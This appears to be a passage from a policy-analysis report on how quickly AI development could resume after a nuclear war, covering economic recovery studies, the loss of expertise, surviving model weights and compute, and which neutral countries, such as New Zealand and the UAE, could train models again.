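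In the Federal Preparedness Agency's study, the economy could supply goods worth $1,045 billion in the first full year after an attack on mostly civilian targets, nearly five times the $212 billion that the planners thought essential. Even with this overall surplus, 16 industries fell short, including those making drugs, telephone equipment and electrical equipment. The planners thought it "most unlikely" that the country could avoid every resulting failure.

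On the other hand, a model that assumes fixed needs can overstate shortages. Hill describes a proposal to produce diesel with simple, improvised equipment long before full refineries were working again. Other researchers suggested using more labor in place of machines or buying scarce goods abroad. Such substitutes would help most with food, fuel and basic transport, but the EUV machines used to make advanced chips could not be improvised.

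The studies also make different assumptions about how long repairs take. In one of Dresch and Baum's runs, a 250-megaton attack on refineries cut output to 22 percent of its pre-attack level in the second year, but output rose to 61 percent in the third because the model assumed that replacing destroyed plants took two years. Sastry and colleagues objected that rebuilding the refineries would require large amounts of fuel just when fuel was scarcest. Their objection is convincing for an attack on energy, but less so for one that leaves most refineries working.

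Most of the optimistic models assumed that money, property rights, law and the profit motive would survive. Hill argued that their results would mean little if the war destroyed these. A few later models tried to include them. Peterson and colleagues at Pugh-Roberts found that above a certain level of damage, people's psychological reactions prevented recovery. In the MIT model, "mild" psychological effects held output at about a quarter of its prewar level for 20 years after the energy attack, and "moderate" effects caused a complete breakdown within three years. Nobody knows how to measure these reactions in advance, so the MIT researchers left them out of their main results.

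Some of the disagreement is about what counts as recovery. In the 1968 study, total output fell to 56 percent of its old level, but output per person fell only to 86 percent because so many people had died. Output per person is a good guide to how well survivors could live, but total output is a better guide to AI development because a large training run costs the same regardless of population.

The date of recovery also depends on whether researchers compare output with its prewar level or with the level it would have reached without the war. If output would have grown 2 percent a year in peacetime, an economy back at 80 percent of its prewar level after nine years would still be a third smaller than it would have been.

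Dresch and Baum's estimate is most plausible for a war that damages many industries to a similar degree and leaves a working government. The MIT estimate is more relevant when an attack destroys an industry that all the others need. Both models treat the United States as one economy, so neither estimates how quickly the least damaged region could recover on its own.

### Japan and Germany after 1945

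The best historical evidence of recovery from bombing comes from Japan and Germany. American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. In 2002 the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that most bombed cities had regained their former rank among Japanese cities within about 15 years. Hiroshima took longer, although its population returned quickly. Because the study compares cities with each other, it shows that people returned to destroyed places but doesn't measure how fast the whole country recovered. Japan's total output didn't regain its wartime peak until about the mid-1950s.

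In Germany, government policy caused some of the delay. According to Hill, the occupying powers kept Nazi price controls, which held relative prices close to those of 1936. People had plenty of money but little to buy, and firms had no reason to produce goods they had to sell below cost. Many people bartered instead. In June 1948 the authorities introduced a new currency, lifted many controls and changed the tax system. Industrial production in the western zones then rose by about half in six months.

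Hill blamed the controls for most of the stagnation before 1948 but acknowledged that social disorder and other Allied restrictions may have contributed. Later growth depended on institutions too. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found in 2004 that bombing had only a temporary effect on the growth of West German cities but a lasting one in East Germany, probably because of the different economic systems.

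Hill concluded that a government should not try to run the whole economy after a nuclear attack, because too few administrators would survive and they would not know what each factory needed. He thought it should instead prepare a new currency before the war and let prices guide most production. A government might still be able to control AI, since seizing a few hundred data centers takes far less information than setting every price. But the data centers' operators would still need suppliers who had a reason to sell to them.

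West Germany and Japan had advantages that would be rare after a large nuclear exchange. Much of West Germany's industry survived the bombing, and its stock of machines and factory buildings was larger in 1945 than in 1936. The United States, whose industry was intact, sent food and fuel and gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan. It gave Japan about $2 billion and bought large amounts of Japanese goods during the Korean War. West Germany and Japan could also import machines and sell their products to a growing world economy.

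Japan and Germany rebuilt their destroyed cities quickly after the Second World War with outside help. A damaged country might get similar help after a limited nuclear exchange. After a large one, the countries best able to give aid in peacetime would be among those needing it. Undamaged countries could still send aid, but they would have smaller economies and would have lost much of their own trade. The Japanese and German recoveries therefore don't show that a country could rebuild quickly alone.

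### What globalization and digital finance change

In 1987 Hill thought researchers had neglected the world economy more than any other important part of the subject, and Stoutland and colleagues found that this was still a gap in the research in October 2025. The number of trade agreements has risen from about 50 in the 1950s to nearly 400. Damaged countries now have more possible suppliers, but they also depend on more factories and ports that a war elsewhere could close.

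Finance has changed at least as much. The Cato Institute study warned in 1982 that the loss of financial records would leave people unable to prove what they owned or owed. Banks can now keep copies in several countries, so the destruction of one city is less likely to erase them. However, payments depend on electricity, telecommunications and data centers, and many of the largest financial centers are in nuclear-armed states or countries under American protection. The EMP Commission warned that a long failure of electronic payments could force people to use cash and later to barter.

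Working factories in undamaged countries would be of little use to AI developers elsewhere until buyers and sellers could agree on a form of payment, because a data center operator cannot barter for specialized spare parts from another continent. Even New Zealand, far from any likely target, could face a severe economic crisis if trade, finance and energy imports failed, according to a 2024 Toda Peace Institute policy brief that Stoutland and colleagues cite.

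Globalization would probably make the first year worse than the Cold War studies assumed. Its effect on later recovery would depend on the size of the war. If most trading countries survived, they could supply what the combatants had lost. If the war destroyed the main ports, banks and industries of several major powers at once, survivors would have to replace goods their countries had not made for decades.

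### Who would pay for AI

A war would scare off many of the private investors who pay for most AI development in peacetime. Most insurance policies exclude war, so a company that lost its data centers would usually receive no payment and could still owe money to its lenders. Share prices would probably collapse, which would make it hard to raise new money. At least after a large nuclear exchange, a government would have to pay for AI development instead.

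The AI spending that would have to be replaced is roughly $550 billion a year, or 1.7 percent of an American economy of about $32 trillion, although foreign buyers pay part of it. This estimate assumes that the 6.89 million B300-equivalents estimated for American production in 2026 cost $40,000 each, or about $275 billion, and that servers, buildings and power equipment double that amount. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, which covers more than AI, equals 0.7 percent of the American economy.

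Governments have spent smaller shares of output on their most urgent research. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program each took about 0.4 percent of American output in their most expensive years. The table shows how long a smaller American economy would take to spend $550 billion, in pre-war prices, on AI at each rate. The first three levels of output roughly match results from the studies above, and the last matches the worst case in the MIT transport test.

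| Output compared with pre-war level | Yearly AI spending at 0.4% of output | Years to spend $550 billion at 0.4% | Years at 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $102 billion | 5 | 1.3 |
| 56% | $72 billion | 8 | 1.8 |
| 30% | $38 billion | 14 | 3.4 |
| 10% | $13 billion | 43 | 10 |

Even the smallest of these economies could pay for a modest AI program. A cluster the size of the one that trained Llama 3 would cost about $1 billion at pre-war prices, including buildings and equipment. A government could therefore afford to run existing models, and it might be able to afford training at the scale of 2024. Going beyond the pre-war frontier would be much harder, because developers had been spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year and planned to spend more.

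The table overstates how rich the smaller economies would be, because people must cover their basic needs before they can pay for research. If those needs take 40 percent of output before the war and output per person then halves, the amount left for everything else falls from 60 percent of prewar output per person to 10 percent. That remainder would have to pay for the army and the repair of roads, homes and power stations as well as AI. Chips would also cost far more if only a few fabs were working.

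Even in a poor country, a government can still divert enough resources to build a weapon it considers essential. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and suffered a famine in 1946 and 1947, yet it tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Soviet scientists could copy stolen American plans, and the state could take the workers and materials it wanted. The Soviet program also had a fixed goal, whereas a government trying to pass the pre-war AI frontier would have to keep increasing its spending without knowing how much would be enough.

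## What would remain of researchers, know-how and trained models

Money alone could not restart AI development, because few people have ever trained a frontier model or run an advanced fab. Some of what they know is in published papers and code, and in the weights of the models they have trained. The rest is unwritten skill, which people pass on mainly by working together. Papers and code exist in so many copies that almost no war could destroy them all, but unwritten skill is lost when people die or teams break up.

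### Where the experts live

By one common measure, China now has more top AI researchers than the United States. The Economist traced almost 4,000 researchers with papers at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and found that about 37 percent worked for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 shares as 11 and 59 percent. The measure probably favors China, because Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while the leading American companies keep much of their work secret.

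*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analyzed every paper accepted for the same conference and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. A war between the United States and China could hit all three.

The teams that build frontier models are small. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026), but many work in sales and other departments. The Economist examined 483 contributors to GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, and even that group included people in marketing and design. Each leading company therefore probably has a few hundred people with direct experience of training frontier models.

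These people also work close together. AI companies in the San Francisco area mostly expect staff in the office at least four days a week, according to The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco for the first time*. One large warhead on San Francisco during working hours could kill most of the people at OpenAI and Anthropic who know how to train a frontier model.

People with ordinary AI skills are much more spread out than frontier researchers. *Scoring Tech Talent 2026*, a study by the property company CBRE based on LinkedIn data, counts 751,000 tech workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada. The San Francisco, New York, Seattle and Washington areas have 37 percent of the American total, so the loss of all four would leave more than 60 percent. Most of the survivors would know how to use or adapt models but would never have trained a frontier model.

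Stanford HAI gives figures on how many people in 21 countries, not including China, have produced AI research, datasets, models or inventions. The table shows the seven countries with the most of them, along with Brazil, which might escape attack.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Share with a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 42% |
| India | 50,460 | 19% |
| Germany | 48,520 | 26% |
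| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51% |
| Canada | 31,450 | 37% |
| France | 18,820 | 41% |
| Australia | 14,540 | 50% |
| Brazil | 11,100 | 18% |

If India, Australia and Brazil escaped attack, they would have about 76,000 of these people, including around 19,000 with doctorates. That is plenty to run and adapt existing models, though few of them have worked on a training run with tens of thousands of chips.

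Chip engineers are concentrated in fewer places than AI researchers are. TSMC had about 84,000 employees at the end of 2024, most of them in Taiwan, and ASML had about 44,000, roughly half of them in the Netherlands.

A country could also lose experts who survived the war. About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a Chinese undergraduate degree, the same share as have an American one. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025. After a nuclear war with China, an American government might bar such people from AI work when it most needed them.

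### What Fogbank shows about unwritten skill

According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and copy it without meeting, and tacit if nobody has written it down and perhaps nobody could. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a limited sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. Anyone who later wanted them would have to reinvent part of the technology instead of copying it.

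Even experts underestimate how much of this skill a project needs. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

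The best-documented case of lost know-how is Fogbank, a material used in the W76, a warhead for American submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. By 2000, when officials planned to refurbish the warhead, nearly all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, allowed two years to relearn the process in a new factory, but the factory opened a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the finished batches. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule, and the trouble with Fogbank cost $69 million.

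Los Alamos later traced the bad batches to a missing impurity. One of the original ingredients had contained it, and the modern process removed it. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so even careful records might not have mentioned it.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the GAO report shows bad management, not a lack of expertise. Management was part of the problem, since NNSA used a small pilot plant less than planned and put off developing a substitute until 2007. But NNSA would have needed neither the plant nor the substitute if it had still had people who could make Fogbank. It eventually solved the problem and, in a reply published by the Center, described the new material as at least as good as the old.

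A later GAO report found that the agency had also poorly documented or rarely practiced its recipes for weapons materials other than Fogbank, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts*. Even good records don't help much if people forget they exist. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado documented how it made plutonium cores from 1952 to 1989, but when it closed, the papers went into a vault and people nearly forgot them, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

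The W76 program took eight years to get from the start of planning to the first refurbished warhead, even though it took place in a rich country at peace. Chipmakers that had lost their experienced staff could face many such problems at once.

### Why chipmaking would lose more than model training

A fab has to repeat physical steps almost perfectly. If a chip needs 1,000 steps, only 37 percent of chips will work when each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when each succeeds 99.99 percent of the time. Engineers raise the success rate by adjusting machines that each drift slightly differently, and they may wait months for a finished wafer before they know whether the adjustments worked. Intel has long copied equipment and procedures from one fab to the next in fine detail, because its engineers cannot always tell which details matter.

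TSMC's first fab in Arizona shows that these skills are hard to transfer, but that it can be done. In 2023 the company delayed production, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. It also trained American engineers in its Taiwanese fabs. By October 2024, according to the head of its American business, the share of working chips was about four percentage points higher than in comparable fabs in Taiwan. So a new workforce can learn within a few years if experienced workers survive to teach it. If a war killed most of TSMC's engineers in Taiwan, the much smaller teams in Arizona and Japan would have to train their replacements.

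Model training is mostly software. If the code and data survive, a computer can repeat the same steps, and a small test run can show within hours or days whether a change helped. Teams still need unwritten skill, such as knowing why a large run has become unstable or which data to leave out, but newcomers have acquired it quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its American rivals with its R1 model. According to The Economist, none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China.

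One person can also carry much of the skill. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Sheehan and Zhuang count its Kimi models among the best that anyone can download. Moonshot and DeepSeek could learn from a steady flow of American research, which survivors would no longer have. Still, a few dozen experienced people with enough chips could probably rebuild a capable training team in a year or two. Rebuilding the staff of a leading chip factory without experienced teachers would more likely take five to ten years.

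### What model weights preserve

A model's weights preserve its abilities even if everyone who built it is dead. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1 terabyte if each weight uses one byte, so it fits on a pocket-sized drive. Flash memory can lose data after a few years without power, while magnetic tape can keep it for about 30 years in good storage.

Survivors with a model's weights could use the model and train it further on new material, which takes far less compute than starting again. The weights do not contain the training data or the methods behind the model, so to build a much better successor, survivors would need large amounts of data and would have to work out any methods that the developer had kept secret.

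Running a trained model depends mainly on memory. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, the compressed weights need 500 gigabytes of memory, so they fit in one server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes in total. Such a server draws up to about 10 kilowatts. A model three times as large would need several linked servers. With 10,000 surviving H100s, a government could run 1,250 copies of Kimi K2, each answering many users at once.

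Survivors could run such a model without AI chips. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word), or 16 gigabytes after compression. A good ordinary server can read about 460 gigabytes per second from its main memory, so it could produce at most 29 tokens per second, and perhaps 10 in practice. That is fast enough to advise one repair crew or doctor at a time, but far too slow to run thousands of AI researchers.

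### Open and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and people all over the world have done so. Only a war far larger than any in the three reference cases could destroy every copy of the leading open models.

Open models are close behind the best closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The strongest open model by this measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The gap could be larger or smaller in other fields, but even a one-year gap would leave survivors with models better than any from 2024.

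Closed weights are at greater risk. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models in the data centers of several cloud companies, so copies probably exist outside the United States, but neither company publishes a list of locations. Models still in testing may exist at only one or two sites. Security measures against theft also make it harder to copy weights in an emergency. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Developers encrypt stored weights, so a surviving drive would be useless if the war had destroyed the keys or killed everyone with access to them.

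A developer could cheaply reduce the risk of losing its trained models by keeping an encrypted copy on another continent and dividing the key among several people. But every additional copy gives thieves another target, and companies worry about theft far more than about nuclear war.

### Whether AI could replace lost researchers

AI companies say that their models already do a growing share of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that, by OpenAI's own assessment, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful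 tasks that took the system four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

Independent tests have been less favorable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In Epoch AI's test described earlier, none of six leading models met the standard for an employee. Surviving AI would therefore be most useful for coding and running experiments, while people chose the questions and judged the answers.

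This is far from enough to replace a lost team. If AI does a share s of the work without help, each surviving researcher can do the work of 1/(1 − s) researchers. At Anthropic's figure of 26 percent, that is 1.35 researchers, which is too high because the AI still needed supervision. To make up for the loss of nine researchers in ten, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work.

Which models survive also matters. If open models had trailed Claude by six months in AI research in August 2026, they would have matched the Claude of February, which led less than 1 percent of the work. While AI is improving this fast, losing the closed weights could eliminate most of the ability to automate research. But if the war came a year or two later, even the open models might be able to do most of the research.

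AI could help more with general reconstruction, where existing knowledge is often enough. It could explain old manuals, write software for power station controls or help a mechanic find a fault. It would help less with chipmaking because models learn mainly from text, and essential details may never have been written down, as with the impurity needed to make Fogbank. AI could suggest experiments and analyze the results, but engineers would still have to spend time processing the wafers.

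### Software progress on surviving chips

Even without new chips, researchers could improve AI by finding more efficient algorithms. By the earlier estimate, a group with a tenth of the pre-war compute would match the old frontier in about seven years if algorithms improved at a quarter of the peacetime rate. This estimate assumes that the group's chips keep working. If 9 percent of them failed each year, the group would need about ten and a half years.

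Even an unlimited number of AI models working as researchers could not speed up research much if they had to wait for experiments. If experiments take up half of a project's time, instant thinking and coding would only double its speed. The models also run on the same chips that the experiments need. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. A project with a small, fixed stock of chips would soon have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

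AI could reduce the need for experiments by choosing them better, stopping unpromising ones early and learning more from each result. But some methods that work well in small models fail in large ones, and others help only at a large scale. Researchers who could not train large models might therefore pursue the wrong methods for years, even with many AI assistants.

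## Which countries could resume AI work and how fast

Chips, copies of models and skilled people would survive in many places after a nuclear war, but few countries would also have food, power and a working government. The countries with the most compute are also the most likely targets. Most of the countries with the best chance of escaping attack have little compute, so the first country to run existing models again might never build better ones.

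### What a country would need

A country is best placed to resume AI work if no weapon hits it and its farms can feed its people with less sunlight. It also needs its own electricity and fuel, AI chips already installed, engineers to maintain them, a government able to ration scarce goods, and trading partners.

Hardly any country meets all of these conditions, but the early stages of recovery do not require them all. Almost any country could run an existing model, but one without trading partners could not get the new chips needed to pass the pre-war frontier.

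A country short of food could trade its spare fuel for another country's spare grain, as long as ships were running. Chips would be harder to buy because every country that had them would probably want to keep them.

### Compute outside the warring powers

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examined nine cloud companies with about 70 percent of the world market. The companies had 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers), and 132 of these offered AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of the 132, the United States had 26, China 22, the European Union 27 and the rest of the world 57. AI chips were present in 33 countries, and 24 had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only such country in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

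These counts show where AI chips are available but not how many there are. The OECD, which collects similar data, warns that cloud companies do not disclose the number of chips at each location. Capacity appears to be far more concentrated than the counts. By the estimates given earlier, all countries other than the United States and China together have about 10 percent of it. The dataset behind those estimates covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, though Epoch AI, which has since retired it, considered its overall distribution representative.

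Ten percent of Stanford HAI's world total is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, much of it in Europe, Japan and South Korea. If a quarter of that 1.7 million were in countries that stayed out of the war, they would have about 430,000. The quarter is a guess, but even a tenth would leave them 170,000.

Most of this compute would probably be in rich countries. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, high-income countries had 97 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers in June 2025. That list omits many commercial AI clusters and much of China's capacity, but it suggests that Australia and the Gulf states have more compute than Argentina or Indonesia.

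Ordinary data centers are more widespread. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* puts world capacity at 67.7 gigawatts, with 69 percent in five countries, which leaves about 21 gigawatts for all the others. Their data centers could supply buildings, power connections and staff, although most would need rebuilding first, as in the United States.

### How the candidates compare

The ratings in the table are for a large nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia that might also involve China. They are judgments about conditions in late 2026.

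| Place | Risk of attack | Food in a severe nuclear winter | Electricity and fuel | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Moderate | Good | Own coal and gas, imported diesel | Moderate |
| New Zealand | Low | Good | Mostly renewable power, imported diesel | Very little |
| Brazil | Low | Fair | Mostly hydroelectric power, own oil | Some |
| Argentina | Low | Good | Own gas and oil | Very little |
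| India | Moderate | Poor | Own coal, imported oil | Moderate |
| Malaysia | Low to moderate | Poor | Own gas and some oil | Moderate |
| Indonesia | Low | Poor | Own coal and gas | Little |
| Gulf states | High | Very poor without imports | Plentiful oil and gas | Moderate, with large sites planned |
| Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | High | Poor | Mostly imported fuel | Moderate, with most advanced chip factories |
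| Surviving parts of the United States | Already attacked | Poor | Own fuel, damaged grid | Probably the most of any country |

Australia is the strongest all-round candidate. It exports food and energy and has thousands of AI specialists. But it imports most of its liquid fuel, and the military sites it hosts jointly with the United States make it a more likely target than New Zealand.

India has far more AI specialists than any other country in the table except the United States, and Epoch AI lists a planned one-gigawatt site in Gujarat with an estimated 450,000 Nvidia processors. India also has nuclear weapons and borders a nuclear-armed rival, and its huge population would be hard to feed in a severe nuclear winter. Malaysia has two of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks outside the United States, both in Johor. It also packages and tests about 13 percent of the world's chips, though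 these are mostly simpler than AI processors.

Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, looked in 2023 for islands whose societies might survive a nuclear winter. They found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu were the most resilient. The last two have hardly any technology industry. Iceland has cheap hydroelectric and geothermal power and some data centers, but it belongs to NATO and has an air base the alliance uses.

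Survivors in the United States could have more compute than all the neutral countries combined. In the earlier example, they could run about 510,000 H100-equivalents. They would also have many of the surviving experts, but AI work would compete for power and fuel with cities short of food.

### New Zealand

New Zealand's prospects are the best documented. In 1986 and 1987 the New Zealand Planning Council asked more than 300 people and organizations how a large war in the Northern Hemisphere would affect their fields. In the scenario, no weapon hit New Zealand, but all trade with the north stopped and the war destroyed some military and communication sites in Australia. Green led the study and later summarized and updated it in *Nuclear War Impacts on Distant, Non-Combatant Countries* (2024), the Toda Peace Institute brief mentioned earlier.

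Distance would protect New Zealand from most of the radiation. Only about 2 percent of the fallout that circles the globe would reach it, and scientists expected too few extra cancers to detect over 70 years. Cooling would slow pasture growth and could ruin wheat, potatoes and other frost-sensitive crops. But because New Zealand exports so much food, Green thought cold alone would be very unlikely to cause starvation. In *Putin and the Bomb*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) also considered the country well placed to feed itself, especially if it prepared.

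Electricity is another strength. In 2024, hydroelectric stations supplied about 58 percent of it, geothermal plants 18 percent and wind 6 percent. Experts consulted for the 1987 study said the hydroelectric stations should run for more than two years without major problems. After that, engineers would have to repair or replace imported parts themselves.

Liquid fuel is the greatest weakness. The only oil refinery stopped refining in 2022, and the minimum stock the government required companies to keep in the country was less than 30 days' supply. Farms, food factories and trucks all run on diesel, so people in cities could go hungry while farmers had more food than they could move. Rationing fuel to a tenth of normal use would stretch 30 days' supply to 300 days. Local oil wells could then provide fuel at roughly the same rate, but only if tankers could carry the crude to Australian refineries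 and bring the fuel back.

Lost trade would damage almost everything else. New Zealand imports its computers, ball bearings, lubricating oil and most of its medicines. The 1987 study estimated that losing northern markets could immediately cut employment by 40 to 50 percent. Without imported insulin, more than 6,000 people with severe diabetes would have died within a year. Boyd and Wilson warn that such losses could reduce the country from flourishing to "mere survival."

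Digital services have made New Zealand more fragile since 1987. Nearly all its overseas communications depend on five undersea cables. Green wrote in 2024 that its cloud computing was effectively all in the United States. Microsoft and Amazon have since opened data centers around Auckland, but a local cloud service could still fail if it had to check passwords or licenses with computers in America.

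A high-altitude nuclear explosion over the region would remove its advantage in electricity. Experts in the 1987 study thought engineers might restore a quarter of the supply within ten days, but only 40 to 50 percent after a year. Those figures are old, and estimates of the damage from an electromagnetic pulse are disputed, as the American assessments show.

New Zealand could probably keep open models running on local servers for years, and engineers could use them to find substitutes for imported parts. But it has too few AI chips for a large training run and no factory that could make more, so it probably could not advance the technology.

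### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has far better prospects than New Zealand for training AI, but worse prospects for feeding its people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the UAE and the United States as the most competitive countries for data centers, largely because major projects start up fastest there. It calculates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. After a war, speed would also matter because chips would deteriorate while they sat in storage or in damaged buildings.

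Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would hold 20 million H100-equivalents, more than Stanford HAI's recent total for the whole world. The campus would still be unfinished if war came in 2026, but it might be complete around 2030. A war in the 2030s could therefore leave one neutral country with enough compute to train a frontier model.

The Emirates are also easy to attack. During the Iran war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, OpenAI's part of the campus, according to Epoch AI. American forces use a large air base near Abu Dhabi, so Russia might also attack the Emirates in a wider war.

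The country would be vulnerable even if it were not attacked, because it imports most of its food and gets nearly all its drinking water from desalination plants, which need power and spare parts. Most workers are foreigners, and many might try to go home. Epoch AI notes the shortage of local workers and doubts that the Gulf was going to host more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centers, since its economies make up only about 2 percent of world output.

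If food shipments kept arriving, the United Arab Emirates could resume training AI models sooner than almost any other country outside the war. In a severe nuclear winter, food exporters would have little to sell, and the government might have to shut down data centers to keep desalination plants and cold storage running.

### A training run after the war

Suppose that a country gathered 50,000 AI chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the top speed of an H100. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, the total would be:

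50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and more than four times the total for the largest version of Llama 3. The 50,000 chips are 0.3 percent of the world total reported by Stanford HAI.

The power needed would be modest for a country with a working grid. In March 2025 xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At the same rate, 50,000 chips would need 75 megawatts, or 180 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. New Zealand's aluminum smelter draws about 570 megawatts, and Green expected the government to close it or cut its power use after a war. Diesel generators would be impractical because they would burn about 45 million liters of fuel over those 100 days.

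Hardware faults would be a bigger problem. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, the run would be interrupted about 2,400 times, or once an hour. If each interruption set the run back 15 minutes, training would take a third longer. At Meta's rates for faulty GPUs and memory, about 1,240 chips would fail. If a third of those failures were permanent, the team would need roughly 400 spares.

The team would also need all the chips in one fast network. A country with 50,000 chips in 50 separate buildings would have to bring them together, then find enough matching cables and switches to connect them. If it could connect only 5,000, the same run would take nearly three years even without breakdowns.

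Training data would be easier to obtain if someone had saved a copy in time. A run this size might use about 25 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 terabytes of text, which fits on five large disk drives. A country that had relied on downloading the data from American servers might have much less.

A shortage of experts could stop the project before it began, or a government could cancel it to save power or protect the chips. The training run might not be worth the trouble anyway, because open models from before the war would already be better than GPT-4. Survivors would probably gain more by training one of those models further on local languages, repair manuals and new scientific results. Training a new model from scratch would make sense mainly to test better methods or to practice for a larger run.

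### Whether neutral countries would share or lose their chips

Even before a war, almost no country can be fully independent in AI, because the minerals, energy, chips, networks and talent it requires are spread across borders, according to Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank. Brookings recommends alliances that reduce the risk of depending on others.

Neutral countries would have much to offer each other after a war. New Zealand and Argentina could send food to the Gulf in return for fuel, and governments could barter the two in bulk even if the banking system had failed. India could provide engineers, and Malaysia could package chips from any surviving Asian factory.

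The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries other than the United States and China should pool enough compute to avoid depending completely on those two. The paper is about peacetime, but the argument would be stronger after a war. Moving the chips would be fairly easy. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 50,000 chips in their servers would weigh about 800 tons, which one small cargo ship could carry. Building a site with enough power and cooling would take longer, and each government would have to trust the one that hosted the chips.

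Foreign ownership would complicate any such plan. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. A neutral government could seize these buildings, but it would have to get the operators' passwords or erase the machines and install new software. The chips could then run open models.

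A surviving power might also claim the chips. An American government that had lost most of its data centers could argue that those in Malaysia or Brazil still belonged to American companies, and it might still have nuclear-armed submarines to enforce the claim. Lehdonvirta, quoted by the NZ Herald, compares countries that produce compute to oil producers, which have had an outsized influence on world affairs. After a war, a neutral country would have the most influence of this kind if it could defend itself or had a strong protector. A weaker country might offer remote access to its data centers to avoid giving up the chips.

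Smaller buyers might be able to smuggle chips instead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $40,000 each, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips, more than the training run above would need. The data suggest that export bans would not keep chips from a buyer who could pay, though they do not prove smuggling.

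### How long each stage would take

No published study estimates how long each stage would take. The ranges below are inferences from the earlier evidence on chips, power, food and expertise, and they assume AI is no more capable than in late 2026. Each range covers the time from the start of the war until the first country reaches that stage, unless otherwise marked in the table.

| Stage | Limited exchange | Large exchange, little cooling | Large exchange, severe nuclear winter |
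|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | No break in most countries | Days to weeks in undamaged countries, 1 to 12 months in the combatants | Weeks to a year at a few sites, 5 to 10 years for wide use |
| Training at the scale of 2023 or 2024 | 0 to 6 months | 6 months to 4 years | 3 to 15 years |
| Passing the pre-war frontier | 3 months to 2 years | 5 to 15 years if East Asian chip factories survive, 10 to 30 years if they do not | 12 to 40 years if an industrial region survives |

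After a limited nuclear exchange, developers would still have nearly all their installed chips. Better algorithms could let them surpass the best prewar AI within two years, even if a war around Taiwan stopped the supply of new chips. Without new chips, however, later advances could still be delayed by several years.

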